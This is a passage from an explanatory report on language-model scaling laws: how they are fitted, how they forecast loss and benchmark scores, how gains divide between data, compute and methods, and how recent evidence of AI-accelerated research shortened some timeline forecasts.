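The remedy is to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters, and Kricheli and colleagues provide a quick test that developers can apply before training. They calculate k^−β for each planned ratio k and check whether the values vary enough to estimate A and B separately. A plan with ten runs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 400 passes. If the 400 is replaced with 100, the plan fails, although it can still pass a fuller calculation for particular model sizes.

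Of 24 published sets of runs, 13 fail, three of them because they use a single ratio. Most of the 13 miss the target by less than a factor of four, which leaves the split between size and data poorly determined but doesn't make the law useless. DeepMind's runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, pass easily, and so do Muennighoff's, so the refitted law does not have this problem.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One set of runs covered a narrow range of 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 training tokens per parameter. The other was a grid that combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text. They fitted four laws to each set and used them to predict the same held-out models. The average error was 0.156 for fits to the grid and 0.237 for fits to the narrow set. Fits to the grid were more accurate in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons,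 even though fits to the narrow set had matched their own runs more closely.

For the Wikipedia collection, the estimated best model size grows with compute as C^0.36 when the law is fitted to the narrow set, and as C^0.68 when it is fitted to the grid. These exponents differ by more than those behind OpenAI's and DeepMind's advice. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the models were tiny and the fit to the grid put the irreducible loss at zero.

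The 97.3% figure also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 1,500 comparisons reuse the same training runs and vary only the fitting. When Kricheli and colleagues used 984 runs published by other researchers, grids did better in only 47% of comparisons with equally large sets of runs at fixed ratios. The mathematical argument against using a single ratio is strong, but the case for preferring a full grid to several well-spaced ratios is much weaker.

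### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Even a well-designed set of runs can leave a forecast uncertain. Researchers fit the additive law by searching for the five constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. The usual program starts from many guesses, adjusts each one until small changes no longer improve the fit, and keeps the best result. But other sets of constants may fit the runs just as well.

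Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for these alternatives in four real sets of runs, including DeepMind's and the ones Meta used to plan Llama 3. They fitted the additive law in the usual way, from 3,125 starting guesses. They then searched for the most optimistic and most pessimistic laws that matched the runs at least as well as that fit, and extended both to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The two laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs.

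These factors are so large partly because loss falls slowly with compute. Under the refitted law, lowering the loss by 1% from its value at Chinchilla's training compute would take about twice that compute, and lowering it by 3% would take 14 times that compute. Two laws that predict similar losses can therefore give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

The range is a worst case because it compares the two most extreme laws. Some of it comes from imperfect fitting. The usual fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible on the measure that the fitting program minimises, and starting from more guesses generally narrowed the range.

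Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a more thorough program that divides the possible constants into boxes. For each box, it calculates a limit on how well any law inside could fit, and it discards the box if it has already found a law that fits better than that limit. The program ends with a law whose fit is provably close to the best possible. But better fitting doesn't remove the ambiguity, since on artificial data, two laws within 1% of the best possible fit still gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 75. The analysis also leaves out random variation between training runs, which would add to the uncertainty.

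Readers often can't tell how much a published law depends on such choices. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 19 provided their analysis code, and only 17 provided their scores or trained models. Twenty-three didn't describe how they had optimised the fit, and 15 didn't explain how they had counted parameters or compute, although the counting method was the main cause of Kaplan's error. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they fitted used fewer than 50. Only 13 trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far researchers can safely extrapolate.

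### Long-range forecasts that succeeded

The best evidence that long extrapolation can work comes from Delphi, a set of language models from the open research project Marin. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, the team registered its forecast before training a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction. If the refitted law's slope near Chinchilla's compute roughly applies here, an error of that size corresponds to only about 15% of the compute.

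*Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the same seven larger runs from 81 smaller ones. The smaller runs used at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and the larger ones used 10²¹ to 10²³.

| Method | Average error in loss, seven larger runs |
|---|---|
| Additive law, plain fit | 0.149 |
| Delphi team's forecast | 0.018 |
| Additive law, corrected by a pretrained prediction model | 0.009 |

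The plain fit's error was eight times the Delphi team's forecast error, although both used small runs from the same suite. An average error of 0.018 also suggests that the forecast for the largest model was more accurate than most, unless the two sources measured loss on different text.

All the Delphi models share an architecture, a data mixture and rules for setting the learning rate. The largest was trained on 24 tokens per parameter, close to the usual compute-optimal ratio. To forecast its performance, the team needed only the combined effect of size and data, which small runs determine well. The successful forecast is therefore little evidence of how well the fitted laws would predict the performance of a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

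*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on particle-collision data. A law fitted to runs with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations predicted the losses of five larger models, trained with up to 113 times the compute, to within 1%. Shorter extrapolations work with less preparation. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to published runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters. With high-loss runs excluded, the formulas predicted the losses of larger models with average errors of 0.8% and 1.3%.

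### From loss to benchmark scores

The usual way to forecast a benchmark score has two stages. Researchers first predict the larger model's loss, either on general text or on the benchmark's correct answers. They then convert the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, such as

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above it, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy rises fastest, and s sets how steep the rise is. The four constants are fitted to models whose loss and accuracy are both known.

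The Delphi team used this approach for tests of general knowledge, coding and maths. Models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations scored close to guessing, even though the probability they gave to correct answers was improving smoothly. Accuracy gave the team almost nothing to extrapolate, so it extrapolated the probabilities and used results from other developers' models to convert them into scores.

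Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that an error in the predicted loss grows when the second stage converts it into accuracy. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and predicted accuracy directly from training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero and a perfect model scores one. If α is 0.2, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by 0.63. Four such increases raise Q from 11% to 25%, 42%, 58% and then 71%, so the gains grow at first and later shrink.

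The direct formula was fitted to runs at 20 tokens per parameter, then used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its average relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. In a fuller set of results covering 12 benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%. Its prediction was within half a percentage point on SciQ, a set of science questions, but off by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

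This is good evidence that direct prediction works over short extrapolations, once models have begun to succeed at a task. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, so their method can't forecast an ability that no small model yet shows. A two-stage forecast might, because the probability of the right answer may improve before the score does.

Direct forecasts across larger increases in compute have also succeeded on suitable measures. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a coding test, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average followed a smooth trend even though success on some problems fell as models grew.

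Krajewski and colleagues also extended their formula to other tokens-per-parameter ratios:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This has the same form as the additive law, so we can calculate which combinations of model size and data give equal benchmark scores the same way we did for equal loss. Each benchmark has its own constants, so benchmarks differ in how much extra data makes up for fewer parameters and in the minimum model size needed to reach a given score. The average error was 1.8 percentage points on held-out runs, which had either more compute or the highest ratio tested, 160 tokens per parameter. The study didn't test the much higher ratios of current small models.

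### How often is a benchmark predictable?

Average scores tend to improve smoothly, but individual tests often do not. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study of overtraining. A simple formula related scores closely to loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. This is compatible with Gadre and colleagues' accurate forecasts of the average score across 17 benchmarks, because irregularities in single tests partly cancel out.

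Predictions of benchmark scores also depend on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher at equal loss on computer code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code while C4's creators removed it, so a C4 model has to be better at language in general to predict code equally well.

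The 39% figure may depend on the test format and the models studied. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another that gave the models a different number of choices. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. Many of Gadre's models were also small, so some of the 46 tasks may have been too hard for them to show steady progress.

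### Predicting the rest of a run

If no single formula fits every benchmark, a neural network might learn the different patterns from past training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such a network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, using 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network predicts a model's remaining benchmark scores from its scores in the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

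Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave the curve an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. About 90% of the improvement over the curve came from learning flexible patterns from earlier scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with 78% of true scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

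Hu and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large on model families outside the training data as on new runs of models in that data. The network's predictions stayed more accurate, including on a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure transformer.

However, the network uses data from the start of the run it is predicting, which most forecasters don't have. It can help a developer decide whether to continue training, but it can't predict how good a model will be before training begins. Given two partly trained models, it picked the one that would finish with the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the S-shaped curve.

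### Which uses of a law are safe?

Predictions are safest for runs whose model size, amount of text and ratio of text to model size fall within the range of runs already trained. The estimate that a model with 17.5 billion parameters needs 2.7 trillion tokens to match a model of GPT-3's shape only partly meets this standard. Its 154 tokens per parameter are within the range of DeepMind's runs, but its training compute is about 90 times DeepMind's largest experimental budget. Llama 3 8B, with 1,900 tokens per parameter, is far outside the range in both tokens per parameter and compute.

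A longer forecast can still work if the training recipe, including the text, stays fixed, as it did for Delphi. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4, their formula still described general question-answering scores, but coding and maths scores fell to about the level of guessing. A developer who changes the data mixture therefore needs new small runs, and a forecaster shouldn't use DeepMind's constants to predict the loss of a Qwen model.

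Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tests, but they are less specific. Held and colleagues point out that clean overall trends can hide differences between the kinds of text being averaged.

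## Which resource should forecasters expect to drive capability gains?

Training compute has been the best single guide to how language models improve, and parameter count alone is a poor one. Whether adding parameters or training tokens matters more depends on the starting model. By late 2026, much of the progress also came from sources that scaling laws based only on parameters and tokens leave out, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when the model is used, and AI systems that speed up research.

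### Two forecasts from 2020

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), written soon after GPT-3 appeared, estimated how well larger models would do on the same benchmarks. Finnveden decided against simply plotting scores against parameters and extending the line, because all eight versions of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text. This made the small versions look too good next to the large ones, so the line would underestimate how much a larger model could gain if its training text grew too.

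Finnveden instead related the scores to each model's loss, then used Kaplan's formula for loss to find the combination of parameters and data that would reach any lower loss with the least compute. Under that formula, the best amount of text for a model with N parameters grows as N^0.74, so compute grows as N^1.74. Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and more likely than not no more than 100,000 to 1,000,000 times.

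The method assumes that two models with equal loss do equally well on tasks, however they reached that loss. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption and noted that it would fail if small models trained on a lot of text were systematically better or worse at tasks than large models with the same loss trained on little text. The assumption later held well in Du and colleagues' tests of prompted models, but less well after fine-tuning.

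Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines (2020), often called the biological-anchors report, relied on parameters more directly. Finnveden describes its main model as follows.

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does per second, and multiply by ten because neural networks are probably less efficient.
2. Convert that into a number of parameters, using the ratio between parameters and computation in current networks.
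3. Use a scaling law to estimate how many training samples a network of that size needs.
4. Multiply by the compute per sample, which depends on how long it takes to tell whether a small change to the network helped.

For next-token prediction, the last step takes a single token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For a task whose results take days to appear, it could take 100,000 times as long. This forecast includes data only as a requirement of a network of a given size, so any error in the size affects the rest of the forecast. That error could be large, since Cotra's 80% interval for the number of parameters ran from 300 billion to 10¹⁸.

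### What Chinchilla changed

After DeepMind's result, forecasters should expect a given benchmark score sooner, because a better split between parameters and data reaches the same loss with less compute. But they should expect a compute-optimal model of a given size later, because it needs more training text. By Finnveden's rule, a model 100 times larger needs 30 times the text and so 3,000 times the compute. If parameters and tokens grow equally, it needs 10,000 times the compute.

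A comment on Finnveden's 2022 update, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, compared the two laws by eye and estimated that 10²⁵ operations could now achieve what would have taken 10²⁷ under Kaplan's. The refitted additive law gives a roughly similar result. If a developer followed Kaplan's advice up to 10²⁷ operations, a compute-optimal run could reach the same loss with 40 to 95 times less compute. The range reflects uncertainty about what Kaplan's advice implies at Gopher's budget.

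In 2023, Finnveden redrew the forecast using DeepMind's scaling law, which predicted faster progress even without data from new models. OpenAI's GPT-4 then matched the trend on average, scoring better than expected on school science questions, worse on two other tests and about as expected on a fourth. Four tests, all close to their maximum scores, are not enough to confirm the method. But Finnveden could check the forecast without knowing GPT-4's parameter count, by using an outside estimate of its training compute and assuming that OpenAI had split that compute well between model size and training data.

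The blogger nostalgebraist went further in *Chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), arguing that data had replaced size as the limit on progress. DeepMind's original constants support this, because they imply that a model trained on 300 billion tokens, the usual amount at the time, could never match Chinchilla's loss, even with infinitely many parameters. With the refitted constants it could, but it would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's training compute.

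Nostalgebraist argues that if developers had to build extremely large models, it would be a sign that they could not get enough text, and a great loss compared with what they could have achieved with more. The argument assumes that models are never trained on the same text twice. Later work on repeated data relaxes that assumption, but only to a limited extent.

### Splitting one improvement between size and data

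Dividing an improvement between parameters and data is easy under the additive law, but it can be misleading. The table uses the refitted law to compare a model that has GPT-3's parameter count and amount of training data with one that has Chinchilla's.

| | GPT-3's shape | Chinchilla's shape | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 70 billion | 0.4× |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.7× |
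| Training compute | 3.15 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ | 1.9× |
| Parameter term | 0.059 | 0.081 | +0.022 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 | −0.057 |
| Reducible loss | 0.191 | 0.157 | −0.035 |

A forecaster who knew only the parameter counts would have predicted a loss 0.022 higher for Chinchilla. Its additional training data more than offsets the effect of its smaller size, so the predicted loss falls by 0.035 overall. By this accounting, data is responsible for 164% of the improvement.

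The breakdown changes if we divide the same improvement between compute and how developers used it. If a developer first splits GPT-3's compute optimally between parameters and tokens, then increases it to Chinchilla's level, the better split lowers the loss by 0.016 and the extra compute lowers it by 0.018. In the opposite order, the extra compute lowers the loss by 0.020 and the better split lowers it by 0.014. Compute now accounts for 53% to 59% of the improvement, and the better split, an improvement in method, accounts for the rest.

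All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things, and none of them establishes a sole cause. Chinchilla's developers could train on 1.4 trillion tokens partly because they built a smaller model. Training a 175-billion-parameter model on the same text would have taken 2.5 times as much compute.

Doubling either parameters or tokens doubles the training compute, but doubling whichever is scarcer at the start brings the larger benefit.

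| Starting point | Fall in loss from doubling parameters | Fall in loss from doubling tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's shape | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla's shape | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B's shape | 0.037 | 0.007 |

In 2020, a forecaster could reasonably have said that adding data would help more than adding parameters. For a heavily overtrained small model, however, adding parameters helps about five times as much as adding data. Forecasters who claim that "data drives progress" therefore need to say which model and date they mean.

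Even these splits depend on the form of the law. The order in which we change parameters and tokens doesn't affect the split under the additive law, but it does under the Skaling law of Videau and colleagues, where part of any improvement comes from the combination of the two. Real models also differ in their text, tokenizer and training method, which the calculation leaves out.

### The case for compute

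The simplest view is that compute drives progress and that N and D only divide it. If a developer always chooses the best split, both drop out of the additive law, and the reducible loss depends on compute alone:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.18)

When compute is split well between model size (N) and training data (D), ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Moderate mistakes in the split raise the loss only slightly, so a forecaster can ignore N and D as long as developers divide their compute sensibly.

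Benchmark results fit this view fairly well. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute. Overall performance on BIG-bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve as scale increased, and Epoch AI considered compute-based forecasts promising.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because developers with more compute usually also have newer methods and better text. A smooth curve fitted to their models attributes the gains from all three to compute. The three don't always increase together, however. Gemma 3 4B beat the older Gemma 2 27B at competition maths with about a twentieth of the training compute, not counting the compute used for its teacher model.

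### The case for data

Those who think data matters most can point to its amount or its quality. On amount, nostalgebraist argues that developers can buy more compute but not much more human writing.

The argument from data quality has become more prominent. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it by training old and new models on both old and new text. The model recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model with newer optimizers, activation functions and position encodings. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger 2025 collection whose creators trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

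Better text accounted for most of the gain, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models was much less important from 2019 to 2024. One reason for caution is that OpenWebText is so small that it would hold back any modern training run, so a comparison with UltraFineWeb reflects differences in both the quality and the quantity of text.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case for 2022 to 2024, when laboratories mostly scaled up models and data. It also points to signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new architectures from DeepSeek and Google, the Muon optimizer, and reinforcement learning. Even reinforcement learning depended partly on data, because it works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start, and better pretraining text had made models good enough to do so.

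Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data bottlenecks would slow progress, but that none is strong enough to stop progress from accelerating.

### The case for better methods

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give the best-known estimate of how fast methods have improved. They collected more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which the effect of a given amount of compute could grow over time. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the same result takes about 65% less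 compute each year.

Over the whole period this comes to a 22,000-fold gain, while raw compute grew about 10-million-fold. Ho and colleagues conclude that compute contributed more. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for a little over 60% of the combined growth.

Other researchers think the estimate for methods is too high, or that it measures something else. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Whitfill's argument that newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed, and that correcting for this could shrink the gain about tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that relaxing the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly that much. It adds that most of the gain might come from better text, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

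Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They measured *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. They added and removed the main innovations since 2012 in small models, and most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard kind of network before transformers. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap. Including published estimates for better text, tokenizers and *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, raises the total to about 76.

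Much of the missing gain appears only in larger models. Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs, so their advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they treat as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| From Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
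| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

Two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. One is the better split between parameters and data, which the previous calculation could attribute to data. Studies of data and studies of algorithms may therefore count the same improvement under different names.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the model that researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the first trend would expect continuing improvements in method, even though the method never improves across the series.

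This analysis also has large gaps. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so the 352 comes from a very long extrapolation, but the two changes still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25%. They didn't run experiments on training text, and their data ends in 2023. Better text might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

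If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many improvements in methods help mainly at large scale, compute and methods are not separate drivers, because slower growth in compute would also slow the gains from methods. Small training runs would benefit least from better methods. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the researchers estimate that a decade of better methods may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

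### How fast is compute growing?

Several growth rates are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Juniewicz and You |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | Emberson |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | You |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | You |
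| Capacity for running AI agents, over one year | 4.6× | Jason Li |

The first figure comes from Juniewicz and You's (2026) study for Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth had been about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the whole stock of chips, including those added in the 2023 surge.

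Individual companies can grow faster than the industry. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending can grow at a different rate from computing power because prices change, and neither equals the compute used in a single training run.

If compute for the largest pretraining runs grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and is split optimally between parameters and data, the additive law predicts that reducible loss will fall by about 15% a year. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as the past rate for notable models, the predicted fall is 22%. Adding Ho and colleagues' trend for improvements in methods to the slower compute growth gives about 30%. Including these improvements therefore changes the forecast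 more than switching between the two compute trends does.

The last row of the table may matter most after pretraining. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as fast as raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Developers can use this capacity to let models reason for longer. It probably helps with reinforcement learning too, since much of that training consists of generating attempts.

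### Gains after pretraining

A scaling law based on parameters and tokens describes a model at the end of pretraining. Reinforcement learning can then raise the model's scores without changing either number by much, and longer reasoning can raise them without any further training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Under the additive law, getting that improvement from pretraining alone would require roughly tripling both parameters and tokens.

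These gains require computation that the pretraining law doesn't include, because reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer. On published charts, their scores tend to rise by a fixed amount each time the number of tokens is multiplied by the same factor, so steady improvement takes exponentially more computation. Generating more tokens can also change the best model size. Roberts and colleagues found that a developer who plans to sample many answers should train a smaller model on more text.

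Rapid growth in reinforcement learning may be temporary. A developer that devotes little compute to it can scale it up quickly by moving compute from other uses, but once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as total compute does. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) says progress could slow at that point. It also forecasts that growth in training compute will slow by around 2029, as investment or chip production capacity reaches its limit.

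Pretraining still affects performance after reinforcement learning. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, reinforcement learning did not change which model size was ahead at maths, although more of it might reorder models that start with similar performance.

### Why some timelines shortened in November 2026

The most prominent recent change in forecasts came in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI ones. They name a study by the independent evaluator METR as their biggest reason for the change, which did not come from a scaling law.

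After working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR staff estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

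The size of the effect is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central argument.

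Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI progress has been 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They then use several methods to forecast when a superhuman researcher will arrive.

| What the method extends | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The authors' full model, keeping only simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| The recent pace of improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
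| The extra research speed gained with each point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up work | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly closely, but they are not independent, since most rely on recent evidence about one company. Only three months earlier, the full model had also given the current speed-up a probability below 4%, and it is still unclear why it was wrong. When the model must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, it forecasts a date later than February 2027.

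The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), used *effective compute*, which combines the amount of compute with improvements in how well developers use it. It estimated how much effective compute would be needed to automate coding, based on trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives engineers, or company revenue. None of these methods starts from parameters or training tokens.

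A scaling law in N and D therefore covers only part of what forecasters now need to predict. It describes pretraining compute and how developers divide it between parameters and data. It can reflect better text or a new architecture only after someone refits its constants. It does not cover reinforcement learning, inference compute, or faster research. METR's result, if it holds, is a reason to expect the constants to change more quickly.

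### What to record for each model

A forecaster who wants to separate these causes later needs more than a parameter count and a score. For each model, the useful details are:

- total parameters, the number used for each token if the model is a mixture of experts, and whether the count includes embeddings
- training tokens, unique tokens and the number of passes over the text
- the source and filtering of the text, the share written by other models, and any teacher used in distillation
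- pretraining compute, with separate figures for reinforcement learning and for running a teacher
- the loss on a fixed text, along with the tokenizer
- the learning-rate schedule, and whether the model is a finished run or a checkpoint
- the data and method used in fine-tuning
- the number of examples in the prompt, attempts per question and tokens generated per answer, as well as any tools the model could use
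- the exact version of each benchmark and how it was scored

Developers rarely publish all of this for their strongest models. When a figure is missing, a range is more useful than a single guess. When Finnveden added Google's PaLM 2 to the 2023 forecast, its size and token count were known only from a press leak. Finnveden compared the model with the trend at a low and a high estimate of its equivalent compute, 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. PaLM 2 fell slightly below the trend at one estimate and slightly above it at the other.
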